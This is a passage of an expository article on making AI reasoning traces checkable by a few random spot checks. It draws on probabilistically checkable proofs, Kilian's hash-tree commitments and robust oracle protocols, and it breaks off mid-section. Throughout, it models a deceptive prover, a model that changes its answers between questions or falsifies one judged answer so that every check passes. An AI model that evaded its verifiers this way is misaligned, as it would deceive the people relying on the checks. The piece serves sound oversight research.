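# Designing AI reasoning traces so that a few random spot checks can expose flaws

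## Why a few random checks usually miss a single flaw

A reasoning trace is the series of written steps a language model gives between a question and its answer. Current models can write arguments with thousands of steps, more than anyone has time to read. An auditor with too many entries to read in a company's accounts picks some at random, checks them carefully, and draws a conclusion about the rest. This method mostly does not work for ordinary arguments, because a long argument can go wrong at a single step, and a few random checks will probably miss it.

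A few random checks may miss a single flaw because of how people write arguments, rather than because of sampling itself. Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* gives the example of a restaurant bill for a million diners, which the obvious method would check by adding it up line by line. In 1992 six computer scientists proved that any such bill, or any formal proof, can be rewritten so that a reader can check it with only a few queries. The rewritten text is called a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP). The theorem does not directly cover a model's reasoning, which is mostly in ordinary language rather than formal logic, and whether such reasoning could have a similar property is an open question.

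### One wrong sign

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical preprints by an unreleased internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with fixes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting one obsolete citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that the cascade was not surprising and that he suspected more errors remained.

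This record is not bad. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls repairs of this kind normal in frontier mathematics. It also reports that 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so nobody needs to sample the steps of those proofs. Someone still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem, which nobody had done when the paper was written. For the remaining results, OpenAI warned in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026, a catalogue of part of the release). Random checks would be useful for those results, and for the much larger body of reasoning outside mathematics that nobody can put into Lean.

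In complexity theory, a prover writes an argument and a weaker party, the verifier, decides whether to accept it. Here the prover is a model, and the verifier is a person or a smaller program. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) use the same roles in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* to describe a person questioning a language model about a claim.

A step is one statement in the trace, together with the earlier statements or given facts that it cites. A flaw is a step that does not follow from what it cites, or a missing step that the conclusion needs. In a spot check, the verifier picks one step, or one small group of steps, at random. The verifier then checks whether the step follows from what it cites, but not whether the cited statements are true.

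Soundness means that the verifier rejects false claims with high probability, whatever the prover does, whether it writes to mislead or accidentally drops a minus sign. Completeness means that the verifier accepts true claims when the proof is honest. Either property is easy to get alone, since a verifier can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything.

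If a trace starts from true facts and every step follows, its conclusion is true. A trace that ends in a false conclusion must therefore have a flaw, so a verifier who reliably catches flaws will reliably reject false claims. Many flawed proofs, however, have true conclusions and only need a repair.

### What sampling catches

Suppose for now that the verifier never misjudges a step. Let ε be the share of possible spot checks that would fail. A single random check then passes with probability 1 − ε. If the verifier makes q checks and draws each one independently, all of them pass with probability (1 − ε)^q, so the chance of catching the flaw is

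1 − (1 − ε)^q.

If one step in a 1,000-step trace is bad, a random check fails with probability ε = 0.001. Twenty checks catch the flaw with probability 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%, so the verifier accepts the broken argument the other 98% of the time. If the trace were written so that the same flaw made 10% of the checks fail, 20 checks would catch it 88% of the time, and 44 checks would catch it 99% of the time.

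| Share of checks that would fail (ε) | Chance that 20 checks catch the flaw | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (one in 1,000) | 2% | 4,603 |
| 1% | 18% | 459 |
| 10% | 88% | 44 |
| 50% | over 99.999% | 7 |

The top row lists 4,603 checks for a trace with only 1,000 steps because each check is drawn at random from all the steps, so the verifier reads some of them several times. A verifier who skips steps already read needs fewer checks, but still has to read 990 of the 1,000 steps for a 99% chance of finding the flaw, so it is simpler to read the whole trace.

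The length of the trace affects the chance of catching a flaw only through ε. In an ordinary argument with one bad step, ε is one divided by the number of steps, so it shrinks as the argument grows. At 10,000 steps, the same 20 checks catch the flaw 0.2% of the time. If a format could hold ε at 10%, 44 checks would catch the flaw 99% of the time, whether the trace had a thousand steps or a million.

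Zhang and colleagues reach the same bound with an everyday example. A model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organizer lists the J requirements the schedule must meet, for example that no speaker has two sessions at once, and tests one at random. Suppose a speaker, Lee, has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. The organizer will see the overlap if they check that pair of sessions, but the chance of drawing it may be only one in J. When the list is long, passing one check is therefore weak evidence that the schedule has no conflicts, although failing one is enough to reject it.

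They also give a rule for when to stop, which shows how little evidence each passed check provides. The organizer keeps a running score that starts at 1. With a perfect checker, each pass multiplies the score by 1/(1 − 1/J), where J is the number of requirements. The organizer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. With 1,000 requirements, each pass raises the score by about a tenth of a percent. For δ = 1%, the score must reach 100, which takes 4,603 passes, the same number as in the table.

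### Two ways for an error to spread

Errors in real arguments can spread, as when the wrong sign at OpenAI invalidated three papers. But an error can make later conclusions false without making the later steps fail their checks.

Suppose the restaurant bill has 1,000 lines, with a running total after each. At line 400 the waiter adds wrongly and writes a total that is $10 too high, which makes all 601 totals from there to the bottom false. A verifier who picks line 700 adds its price to the total from line 699 and finds that the result matches what the waiter wrote. The same happens at every line except line 400, so only one of the 1,000 possible checks fails, even though more than half of the totals are false.

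An error in one running total makes the later totals false too, but each of them still follows validly from the one before, so spot checks on those steps pass. Only failing checks count toward ε, so a trace can be full of false statements and still have an ε of one in a thousand. Error amplification requires more than the spread of false statements. A format has it if any single flaw makes a large share of the possible spot checks fail.

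The same thing can happen between papers. Suppose a perfect referee picks 20 of the 722 manuscripts at random and reads each in full. The chance of picking at least one of the three withdrawn papers is about 8%. But if the two dependent papers cite the construction and build on it correctly, a referee who trusts the citation will find nothing wrong in them. Only the paper with the sign error would then fail, and the chance of picking it is under 3%.

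To check whether line 700 is *true*, and not just whether it follows from line 699, the verifier would have to add up the first 700 prices, which is the work that sampling was supposed to avoid. Sometimes a falsehood carried over from an earlier line leads to something absurd, such as a negative length, and an alert reader will notice. Mathematicians find real errors this way, but the method can't guarantee that a flaw will be found, because a false statement may have no absurd consequences that anyone can see, and a deceptive prover would avoid them.

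For some kinds of work, amplification takes little computation. Suppose a prover multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, and claims that the product is C. C has a million entries, so checking 20 at random has only a 0.002% chance of finding a single wrong one. Zhang and colleagues mention a better test, devised by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. The verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. Each test takes a few million multiplications, against a billion for computing the full product by the usual method. Suppose the entry in row i and column j of C is wrong. Changing the j-th entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in row i, so that difference can be zero for at most one of the two values. At least half of all possible columns r therefore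 expose the error, and 20 tests all miss it less than once in a million times.

Each run of Freivalds' test uses the whole of the claimed matrix product C, so it is not quite a spot check. It still shows that a random test can have a good chance of catching even a tiny error. The test relies on the algebraic structure of matrix multiplication, and an argument in English has much less of that structure.

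### Four conditions

Exposing flaws in a model's reasoning with a few random checks requires a format that amplifies errors, local checks that the verifier can do reliably, a prover that finalizes the trace before the verifier chooses the checks, and a model that can learn to write in the format.

The format has to make every flaw cause many checks to fail, not just typical flaws. Suppose most kinds of flaw make 10% of checks fail, but one kind makes only a single check fail. Soundness has to hold whatever the prover does, so it is limited by the chance that random checks catch that one kind.

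Amplification is also trivial to get if the checks can be any size. If the whole argument were merged into a single step, any flaw would make every check fail, but each check would mean reading everything. So the local checks have to be small, and easy enough for the verifier to get right. People and programs that judge text both misread things, which the sampling formula doesn't account for, and every flaw they look at and miss lowers the real chance of detection. Keeping checks easy can conflict with amplification, since one way to make a flaw show up in many places is to tie each step to many others, which makes each step harder to check.

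The schedule must also stay fixed while the organizer asks questions. Otherwise, when the organizer asks about Lee's two sessions, the model can move the panel to 10:45 and pass, then move it back when the organizer asks about the room. Each answer passes, even though no single schedule satisfies them all. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by keeping the schedule and the records fixed throughout, and by having the organizer write the list of requirements before the dialogue begins. A manuscript that is already public meets this condition as long as the checks concern that version, but a conversation in which the model fills in details on request does not. The organizer may still follow up on suspicious answers, provided some share of the checks, set in advance, remains random. If that share is one half, the guaranteed chance of catching a conflict in each round falls from 1/J to 1/(2J).

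Last, a model has to be able to produce such traces with a reasonable amount of computation. Quanta Magazine reports that a prover would have needed thousands of years to write one of the first PCPs for any practical computation. The model also has to be very accurate, because the format makes checks fail for harmless slips as well as fatal ones. Suppose that a model makes one slip per 1,000 steps on average, at random, and that most of its slips are easy to repair. It will write a clean trace of 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time. In an ordinary format, 20 spot checks would miss the slips in nearly all of the remaining traces. In a format where any slip makes 10% of checks fail, 44 checks would reject 99% of those traces, including ones with true conclusions.

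## How a probabilistically checkable proof spreads one error

For formal claims, the PCP theorem provides a format that amplifies errors. It covers NP, the class of claims whose proofs a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the claim's length. One example is the claim that a certain map can be colored with three colors so that no two neighbors match. A coloring proves this claim, and a program can check the coloring border by border. Another example is the claim that a statement has a formal proof of at most a given number of lines.

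### The theorem

Let n be the length of the claim in bits. For every problem in NP, the theorem guarantees a verifier that works like this:

- The prover writes a proof no longer than some fixed power of n.
- The verifier reads the claim and draws O(log n) random bits, meaning at most a constant multiple of the logarithm of n. These bits determine C places in the proof, where C is a constant that stays the same for claims of every length.
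- The verifier reads the C bits at those places and accepts or rejects.
- If the claim is true, some proof makes the verifier accept every time.
- If the claim is false, the verifier rejects every possible proof with probability at least 1/2.

In *CSE 533*, the notes for a University of Washington course, O'Donnell (2005) gives 100 as a sample value for C and adds that reading three bits is essentially enough. In Johan Håstad's three-bit version, an honest proof has a tiny chance of failing, and a false claim passes slightly more than half the time.

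Under the theorem as stated, ε, the share of possible checks that fail, is at least 1/2 for any proof of a false claim. Seven independent checks then catch the false claim 99% of the time, however long the proof is.

The limit on randomness keeps the list of possible checks short. A verifier with 3 log₂ n random bits, for instance, has only n³ checks to choose from. Each check can be written as a small constraint on the bits of the proof. If the claim is true, some proof satisfies every constraint, whereas any proof offered for a false claim breaks at least half of them.

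László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy showed in 1991 that a verifier could check a proof by reading a number of bits that grows as a power of log n. Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra cut this to about the square root of log n. *Proof Verification and Hardness of Approximation Problems* (1992), by Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Szegedy, reduced it to a constant. These five and Safra usually get credit for the theorem.

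The theorem reduces how much of the proof the verifier must read, but not necessarily how long checking takes. O'Donnell points out that the verifier's preparatory work on the claim may take longer than checking an ordinary proof from start to finish. The 1991 result also saved time, but only if the claim was already encoded in an error-correcting code.

### A computation as equations

*Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, the full version of the 1992 paper, contains a construction simple enough to follow by hand. It starts from a circuit, a network of gates that each turn one or two bits into one bit. Any program that checks a proof can run as such a circuit, and the prover claims that some input makes the circuit output 1.

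The prover's assignment gives a bit for every input and for the output of every gate. Each gate then becomes an equation, with arithmetic modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. As an example, take the false claim that some bit and its opposite are both 1. Let x₁ be the bit, x₂ the output of a NOT gate on x₁, and x₃ the output of an AND gate on x₁ and x₂. The equations are:

- NOT equation: x₁ + x₂ + 1 = 0
- AND equation: x₁x₂ + x₃ = 0
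- output equation: x₃ + 1 = 0

No choice of three bits satisfies all the equations, but a cheating prover can break only one, for example by choosing 1, 0, 1. The NOT and output equations then hold, but the left side of the AND equation is 1·0 + 1 = 1 instead of 0. In a circuit with a million gates, the prover may also need to misstate only one gate, just as the restaurant bill had only one wrong addition.

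### The table of sums

The prover replaces the assignment with a table that lists the sum, modulo 2, of each possible subset of the assignment's bits. For a three-bit assignment, the table has eight entries because three bits have eight subsets.

| Bits in the sum | Entry for the assignment 1, 0, 1 | Entry for the assignment 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 |
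| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₃ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ + x₃ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 0 | 1 |

Changing x₁ from 1 to 0 changes every sum that includes x₁, which is 4 of the 8 entries. Two different assignments of the same length always disagree on exactly half of the table. For any bit on which they differ, we can pair each selection that leaves the bit out with the same selection plus the bit, and the assignments disagree on exactly one member of each pair. Arora and colleagues call this the parity encoding, also known as the Hadamard code.

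### Testing the table

A cheating prover could fill the table with bits that are not the sums of any assignment. An honest table is linear, meaning that its entries satisfy f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b) for any two selections a and b, where a + b is the selection of the bits that appear in exactly one of them. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld turned this into a test in which the verifier draws a and b at random, reads the three entries, and checks whether the equation holds.

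A table is δ-far from linear if every linear table differs from it in at least a fraction δ of its entries. The linearity test fails on such a table with probability at least δ. If the prover flips the last entry in the column for 1, 0, 1, the column becomes 1/8-far from linear, and the test fails for 18 of the 64 possible pairs of a and b, or about 28%.

O'Donnell's notes give a short proof of the guarantee using Fourier analysis. Each linear table's score is the share of entries on which it agrees with f minus the share on which it disagrees. The squares of these scores always add up to 1, and their cubes add up to the chance that the test passes minus the chance that it fails. Since the squares add up to 1, the sum of the cubes can't be more than the largest score. If f is δ-far from linear, the largest score is at most 1 − 2δ, so the test must fail with probability at least δ.

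A table that usually passes may still contain a few wrong entries, and the prover could have put them where the verifier needs to look, so the verifier avoids reading the entries it needs directly. To learn the entry for a selection a, it draws a random selection r and computes f(a + r) + f(r). Each of the two entries it reads is at a uniformly random position on its own, so if a share δ of the table is wrong, the answer is right with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This method, also by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, is called self-correction.

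### One broken equation, half of the sums

The verifier can now test all of the equations at once. It flips a coin for each equation, adds up the left sides of those that come up heads, and checks whether the total is 0. If every equation holds, the total is always 0. If at least one equation fails, the total is 1 with probability exactly 1/2. This is because the verifier can leave the coin for a failing equation until last. Whatever the total is by then, including that equation changes it and leaving it out does not, so exactly one result of the last coin gives a total of 1.

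With the assignment 1, 0, 1, only the AND equation fails. Four of the eight possible selections of equations include it, so half of the random sums expose it. With a million equations and one wrong gate, a random sum still exposes the error half the time, while checking a single random gate would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

A sum of half a million equations involves far too many bits to read one by one, which is why the prover had to write a table. Any such sum consists of a constant, some single bits and some products of two bits. One entry in the table of sums gives the total of the single bits. For the products, the prover supplies another table, with the sum of every possible selection of the products xᵢxⱼ. In the example, the NOT equation plus the AND equation gives

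1 + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + x₁x₂.

For the assignment 1, 0, 1, the entries for x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁x₂ are both 0. The total is 1, and the check fails.

The prover can still cheat by writing a table of products that doesn't match the table of sums. If one table has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 but the other has x₁x₂ = 1, both tables can be perfectly linear, and all the equations appear to hold. To catch this, the verifier draws two random selections of bits, multiplies their sums, and compares the result with the matching entry in the table of products. For example, (x₁ + x₃)·x₂ has to equal x₁x₂ + x₃x₂. If the tables don't match, the comparison fails with probability at least 1/4. Arora and colleagues get this from Freivalds' test for matrix products.

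Suppose in each round the verifier runs the linearity test on both tables, makes one comparison of products and tests one random sum of equations, with self-correction for the last two. It reads 16 bits per round. The bounds in O'Donnell's notes imply that for a false claim each round fails with probability at least 1/28, whatever the prover has written. So 127 rounds, or about 2,000 bits, catch a false claim 99% of the time, regardless of the circuit's size. The verifier still has to go through all of the equations to work out which entries to read.

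The construction amplifies errors in the assignment, but not copying errors in the tables. Random checks almost never detect one wrong entry in a huge table, and self-correction makes it harmless. The checks do detect a wrong value for a gate once the prover has encoded it, even if the claim is true and another assignment would satisfy every equation.

### Shorter proofs from polynomials

For N bits, the table of sums has 2^N entries and the table of products has 2^(N²). Three bits need 8 and 512 entries, but ten need 1,024 and about 10^30, so this version of the proof is practical only for tiny circuits. Checking it also takes on the order of N² random bits, far more than the theorem allows.

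Low-degree polynomials spread errors at least as well and take much less space. Suppose the prover works modulo 11 and finds the polynomial of degree at most 2 whose values at 0, 1 and 2 are the bits 1, 0, 1. This polynomial is (t − 1)², and the prover writes down its values at all eleven points. If the first bit changes to 0, the polynomial becomes t(t − 1)/2, and 9 of the 11 values change. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree on at most two points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2, which has at most two roots.

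Encoding an assignment as a polynomial saves space when the assignment is longer. A thousand bits need a polynomial of degree up to 999. Modulo the prime 10,007, its table has 10,007 entries instead of 2^1,000, and the tables for any two different assignments differ in at least 90% of their entries.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends the argument about roots to polynomials in several variables. If each variable can take p values in a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime p, a nonzero polynomial of total degree d is zero at no more than a fraction d/p of all points. Two different polynomials of degree d therefore disagree on at least a fraction 1 − d/p of the points.

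Several variables are useful because the verifier also has to test that the table comes from a polynomial of low degree. With one variable, a polynomial of degree at most 999,999 can fit any million values, so the test for a million bits would have to read more than a million entries. Arora and colleagues place the bits on a grid with more dimensions. A million bits fill a cube with sides of 100, and a polynomial in three variables with total degree at most 297 can take these bits as its values. Along any straight line, it becomes a polynomial in one variable of degree at most 297, so the verifier can pick a random line and test about 300 values on it. Modulo a prime near 3,000, the table has about 27 billion entries, which is a lot for a million bits but far fewer than 2^1,000,000.

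The number of variables grows slowly with n, so the number of entries the verifier reads grows only as a power of log n. Proof composition, introduced by Arora and Safra, reduces that number to a constant. The verifier's remaining check is a small computation, so the prover can supply a PCP for that check too. Once composition has shrunk the check enough, even the exponentially long tables of sums add little to the total length.

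Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*, prove the theorem without composition. They encode polynomials in a new way that lets a verifier test their degree by reading a constant number of bits. Pseudocode for the whole verifier fits on about a page. Their own proof is written in the ordinary way, so a single error can invalidate it. In October 2026, two months after posting it, they revised it to fix an error in one lemma and changed the tests to match.

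### Gap amplification

In 2005 Irit Dinur found a different proof of the theorem. According to O'Donnell, the original proof may have run to 100 pages, and Dinur's takes about a dozen. *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2007) starts from a graph in which each vertex holds a symbol from a finite alphabet, such as one of three colors. Each edge constrains the symbols at its two ends, for example by requiring them to differ.

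If no assignment satisfies all of the constraints, the best one may still break only one in a million. Dinur's method transforms the graph in rounds. Each round at least doubles the smallest share of constraints that an assignment can break, until this share reaches some constant. Starting from one in a million, that takes about 20 doublings. Each round also enlarges the graph by at most a constant factor. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the graph's original size, so the graph grows overall by a factor of at most a fixed power of that size.

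In each round, every vertex gets a longer label, with a claimed symbol for each vertex within about t/2 steps of it, where t is a fixed number. Each new constraint corresponds to a walk of t steps through the graph. To test it, the verifier reads the labels at both ends of the walk, checks whether they agree on the vertices they both cover, and checks the old constraints between those vertices. Many walks pass near any single edge, so one broken edge breaks many of the new constraints. This works only if the graph is an expander, meaning it has no bottlenecks that keep walks from spreading out. Dinur ensures this beforehand by adding edges with constraints that always hold.

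The walks raise the share of broken constraints by a factor of roughly √t, but they also greatly increase the number of possible labels. With three colors, ten edges at each vertex and walks of four steps, a label covers up to 100 vertices, so there are up to 3^100 possible labels. Dinur deals with this by composition, which replaces each new constraint with a small PCP for it. Each constraint has a constant size, so its table of sums does too, however long it is compared with the constraint. Composition loses part of the gain, but if t is large enough, the share of broken constraints still doubles overall.

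### How long the proofs are

The 1992 theorem guarantees only that the length of the proof is some power of n. In 1994 Alexander Polishchuk and Daniel Spielman reduced it to n^(1+c) for any constant c > 0. Dinur reached n times a power of log n. She started from a short PCP by Eli Ben-Sasson and Madhu Sudan, in which the share of broken constraints was already large enough that about log log n rounds of amplification sufficed.

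*Constant-Query PCPs of length O(n log n) for Circuit-SAT* (Gay and Jeronimo, November 30, 2026) sets the current record with a proof of O(n log n) bits for a circuit with n gates and wires. The verifier still reads only a constant number of those bits. The construction uses a new error-correcting code instead of ordinary polynomial tables. If one equation fails at a single point, the auxiliary text the prover must supply either breaks a rule that the verifier can test locally or is nonzero in a constant fraction of the places where it should be zero. The remaining factor of log n comes from the circuit's wiring, which the proof records as about log n rounds of swaps. Whether a proof of O(n) bits can work with a constant number of queries is still an open problem.

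These proofs are less practical than the formula makes them look. For a million gates and wires, n log₂ n is about 20 million, but Gay and Jeronimo describe the constants that multiply it as "astronomical" and have not tried to reduce them.

Bafna, Minzer and Vyas (2024), in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, build proofs of length n times a power of log n in which the verifier reads only two symbols, each with more than two possible values. The chance of accepting a false claim can be set in advance to any small constant. Dinur's earlier two-query proofs of similar length guaranteed only that this chance was at least a fixed amount below 1.

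### Fixing the proof before drawing the checks

These guarantees all apply to a fixed text. A prover who makes up entries on request can pass every test, because the answers don't have to come from a single table. When the verifier asks for f(a), f(b) and f(a + b), the prover can answer with any two bits and their sum. When the verifier tests a random sum of equations, the prover can pick answers that make the total 0.

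The prover could send the whole proof in advance, but it is longer than the original argument, and the verifier would have to receive and store it only to read a few bits. In 1992 Joe Kilian found a way around this with a commitment, a short message that fixes a long text. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string, often 256 bits. The function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. Kilian's protocol then goes as follows:

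1. The prover writes the PCP and hashes each entry. The prover then hashes these hashes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. The prover sends only the root.
2. The verifier draws the random bits for the PCP check and sends them to the prover.
3. The prover sends the entries that the random bits point to. With each entry come the neighboring hashes along its path up the tree.
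4. The verifier recomputes each path and confirms that it ends in the root, then runs the PCP check on the entries.

An entry comes with three neighboring hashes in a table of eight, and about 30 in a table of a billion. To change an entry after seeing the random bits, the prover would have to find a hash collision somewhere along the path.

Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2024) show in *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* that the chance of accepting a false claim is at most the sum of the PCP's own error, the chance that an attacker breaks the commitment, and a small tolerance. In their proof, they restart a cheating prover many times with different random bits and collect the entries it returns. Either these entries fit together into a single PCP, so the ordinary guarantee applies, or the prover has given two different valid answers for the same position, which breaks the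 commitment.

The restarts weaken the bound because the commitment has to withstand an attacker who runs longer than the cheating prover, by a factor of about the proof's length divided by the tolerance. For a proof with a billion entries and a tolerance of one in a thousand, this factor is about a trillion. Kilian's protocol is also sound only against provers with limited computing power, whereas a PCP that the verifier already holds is sound against any prover.

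A text short enough to send in full needs no hash tree, as long as the verifier draws the random bits after the text arrives, or at least keeps them secret until then.

### Precise constraints

Both polynomials and gap amplification require every step of the original argument to be a precise constraint over a finite alphabet. Dinur defines a constraint as a list of places in a text and the set of symbol combinations that are acceptable there. On the restaurant bill, one such constraint is that the total on line 700 equals the total on line 699 plus the price on line 700. The digits are a finite alphabet, and a small circuit can do the addition. Steps in a Lean proof also qualify, but a step such as "the evidence favors this explanation over the others" does not, because nobody can list the combinations of words for which it holds.

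The random sum of equations needs exact constraints, because a single misjudged equation can turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose a person judges each step of an argument correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent mistakes. If the verifier combined 500 of these judgments into one sum, the sum would be wrong about 32% of the time, even for a flawless argument.

The verifier also has to know each equation beforehand to work out which table entries to read. Some steps rely on an oracle, a source that answers questions but that nobody can inspect, such as a person's judgment. Such a step has no gates inside it for the prover to turn into equations.

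## What happens when steps need human judgement

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a long contract as an example of work that only human judgment can check. Suppose a model drafts a contract with 1,000 clauses and claims that every clause is acceptable. A lawyer can judge any single clause. Complexity theorists model each judgment as an oracle gate, which passes a question to an oracle, in this case the lawyer, and returns the answer.

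A PCP still works for every step outside the oracle gates. The prover can write down all the questions and answers as ordinary data, then prove that the procedure leads to those questions and that the answers lead to the conclusion. But the PCP can't show that the lawyer would give those answers.

### Why a person has no polynomial

Polynomial encodings evaluate a computation at points where it was not originally defined. An AND gate takes two bits, x and y, but its polynomial, xy, can also be evaluated at x = 7 and y = 3, where it equals 10 modulo 11. If a step instead relies on a lawyer's answers to two questions, numbered 0 and 1, the lawyer can't supply a value at 7 because no question corresponds to that number.

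The verifier could try to construct an answer from the lawyer's answers. If those are H(0) and H(1), written as bits, the polynomial (1 − t)·H(0) + t·H(1) equals H(0) at t = 0 and H(1) at t = 1. At t = 7 it equals 5·H(0) + 7·H(1) modulo 11, so computing it requires both answers. When questions are m bits long, the same construction at a typical point combines the answers to all 2^m possible questions. For 30-bit questions, or about four letters, that is more than a billion answers.

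A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* shows that the PCP theorem does not relativize, using an oracle that answers yes or no to any string of bits. The claim to be proved is that the oracle answers yes to some string of n² bits. An honest prover can name the string, and a single question to the oracle confirms it.

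Suppose n is 20 and the verifier reads only 20 bits of the proof. For any given coin flips, those bits can take about a million values, so the proof can lead the verifier to query the oracle on only a tiny fraction of the 2^400 strings. At least one string is therefore almost never queried, whatever the proof contains. If the oracle answers yes only on that string, the claim is true and an honest proof convinces the verifier. Changing that yes to a no would make the claim false, but the same proof would still convince the verifier nearly as often. Since the theorem itself fails here, a different proof of it, such as Dinur's, can't help.

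The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has turned this into a rule of thumb, which Chen and colleagues quote: a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which a prover tries to convince a verifier. The team reasons that human verifiers look like oracles, since we can ask them questions but can't treat them as circuits.

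The team calls the rule a heuristic and accepts that someone may find a useful exception. The rule applies when people, or something equally messy, check the work. Other techniques are available when a program can check it, as with Lean proofs. Relativizing is also not sufficient, because a shared oracle represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the machine's own intuition.

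### One changed answer

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no general method can verify computations that use an oracle while querying the oracle only a few times. ROM stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random strings that never change once drawn. For essentially any running time t, there is a computation of t steps that no verifier can check if its number of queries grows more slowly than t. Chiesa and Liu (2020) had already proved similar limits for PCPs. The newer theorem also covers protocols like Kilian's, which only have to be secure against provers with limited computing power.

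The proof compares two oracles that differ in a single answer. Suppose the lawyer would reject clause 612 and accept the other 999, so the model's claim about the contract is false. A cheating prover runs the honest prover's program but changes the answer on clause 612 to yes. It then sends exactly the messages an honest prover would send if the lawyer had accepted that clause, so the hashes match and the PCP checks pass. Only a verifier who asks the lawyer about clause 612 can tell the difference, and a few random questions will probably miss it.

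Exchanging more messages doesn't help, and limiting the prover's computing power doesn't either, because this way of cheating takes no more work than following the protocol honestly. The theorem holds even if the verifier can run for longer than the original computation and receive a longer proof.

However, the theorem is a worst-case result. Human judgements, unlike random answers, often follow a pattern, so a lawyer who rejects one indemnity clause will probably reject a similar one. The theorem also does not rule out methods that work only for some computations or some oracles. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) note in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that earlier work got around the limit by assuming either that the prover faces an honest opponent, as in debate, or that the conclusion still holds if some answers are wrong.

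### Conclusions that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues take the second route. A computation that puts ℓ questions to its oracle is ε-robust if an adversary who changes up to εℓ of the answers cannot alter its output on any input.

When later questions depend on earlier answers, the definition must specify what counts as a change. Suppose the first question in the procedure is whether a document is a lease. If the adversary changes that answer from yes to no, the next questions may be about sales law instead of tenancy law. The lawyer's correct answers to those irrelevant questions don't count as errors, so the adversary has made only one change.

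For robust computations, Chen and colleagues give a protocol based on the hash tree from Kilian's protocol:

1. The verifier sends a key for the hash function and the settings for Kilian's protocol.
2. The prover carries out the whole computation, lists all ℓ questions with their answers, and sends the root of a hash tree over the list.
3. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a list that matches the root, and that with these answers the computation asks exactly these questions and accepts. This step needs no oracle, because the answers are now data.
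4. The verifier picks 2/ε places on the list at random. The prover reveals the questions and answers there, with the hashes that connect them to the root.
5. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle, and accepts if every answer matches and all the other checks pass.

Because the computation is robust, its conclusion is still right if at most a share ε of the listed answers are false. If more are false, the chance that all 2/ε checks miss them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 1/e² (about 14%). For ε = 10%, the verifier asks 20 questions, however many the computation used.

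The last two steps are ordinary spot checks, and no encoding spreads a false answer to other places on the list. The protocol works because a cheating prover needs many false answers to change a robust conclusion, so the argument must already be one that a few false answers can't overturn.

Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, which could find hash collisions. In it, the prover first sends checksums of the list, long enough that no two lists sufficiently close to the true one share them. This version requires more resources. If the questions form d levels, each depending on answers from the levels before, the verifier asks roughly d/ε questions. The checksums also grow in proportion to the number of answers the prover could falsify without changing the conclusion.

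Both versions require the honest prover to know all ℓ answers. If a lawyer had to supply them, the spot checks would save no work, so in practice a model would have to predict the lawyer's answers. Suppose it predicts 98% of them correctly. A 10%-robust conclusion would still hold with 2% of the answers wrong, but 20 randomly checked answers would all match the lawyer's only 67% of the time, so the verifier would reject a third of the honest proofs. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but would then need more checks to catch a dishonest prover.

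An oracle also gives one definite answer to each question, but experts often don't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming (secretly working against its overseers). Dividing a vague research task into smaller questions leaves some like this, on which experts disagree. The division is still useful if the smaller questions are easier to judge, but whether a listed answer counts as false may depend on which expert the verifier asks.

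### A majority and a chain

How much robustness helps depends on how a conclusion uses its judgments. Suppose first that the model claims only that most of the 1,000 clauses favor the client, but the lawyer would say yes for 400 and no for 600. To make this false claim look true, the model has to change at least 101 answers from no to yes. At least 10.1% of the list is then false, so 20 random checks catch the model about 88% of the time.

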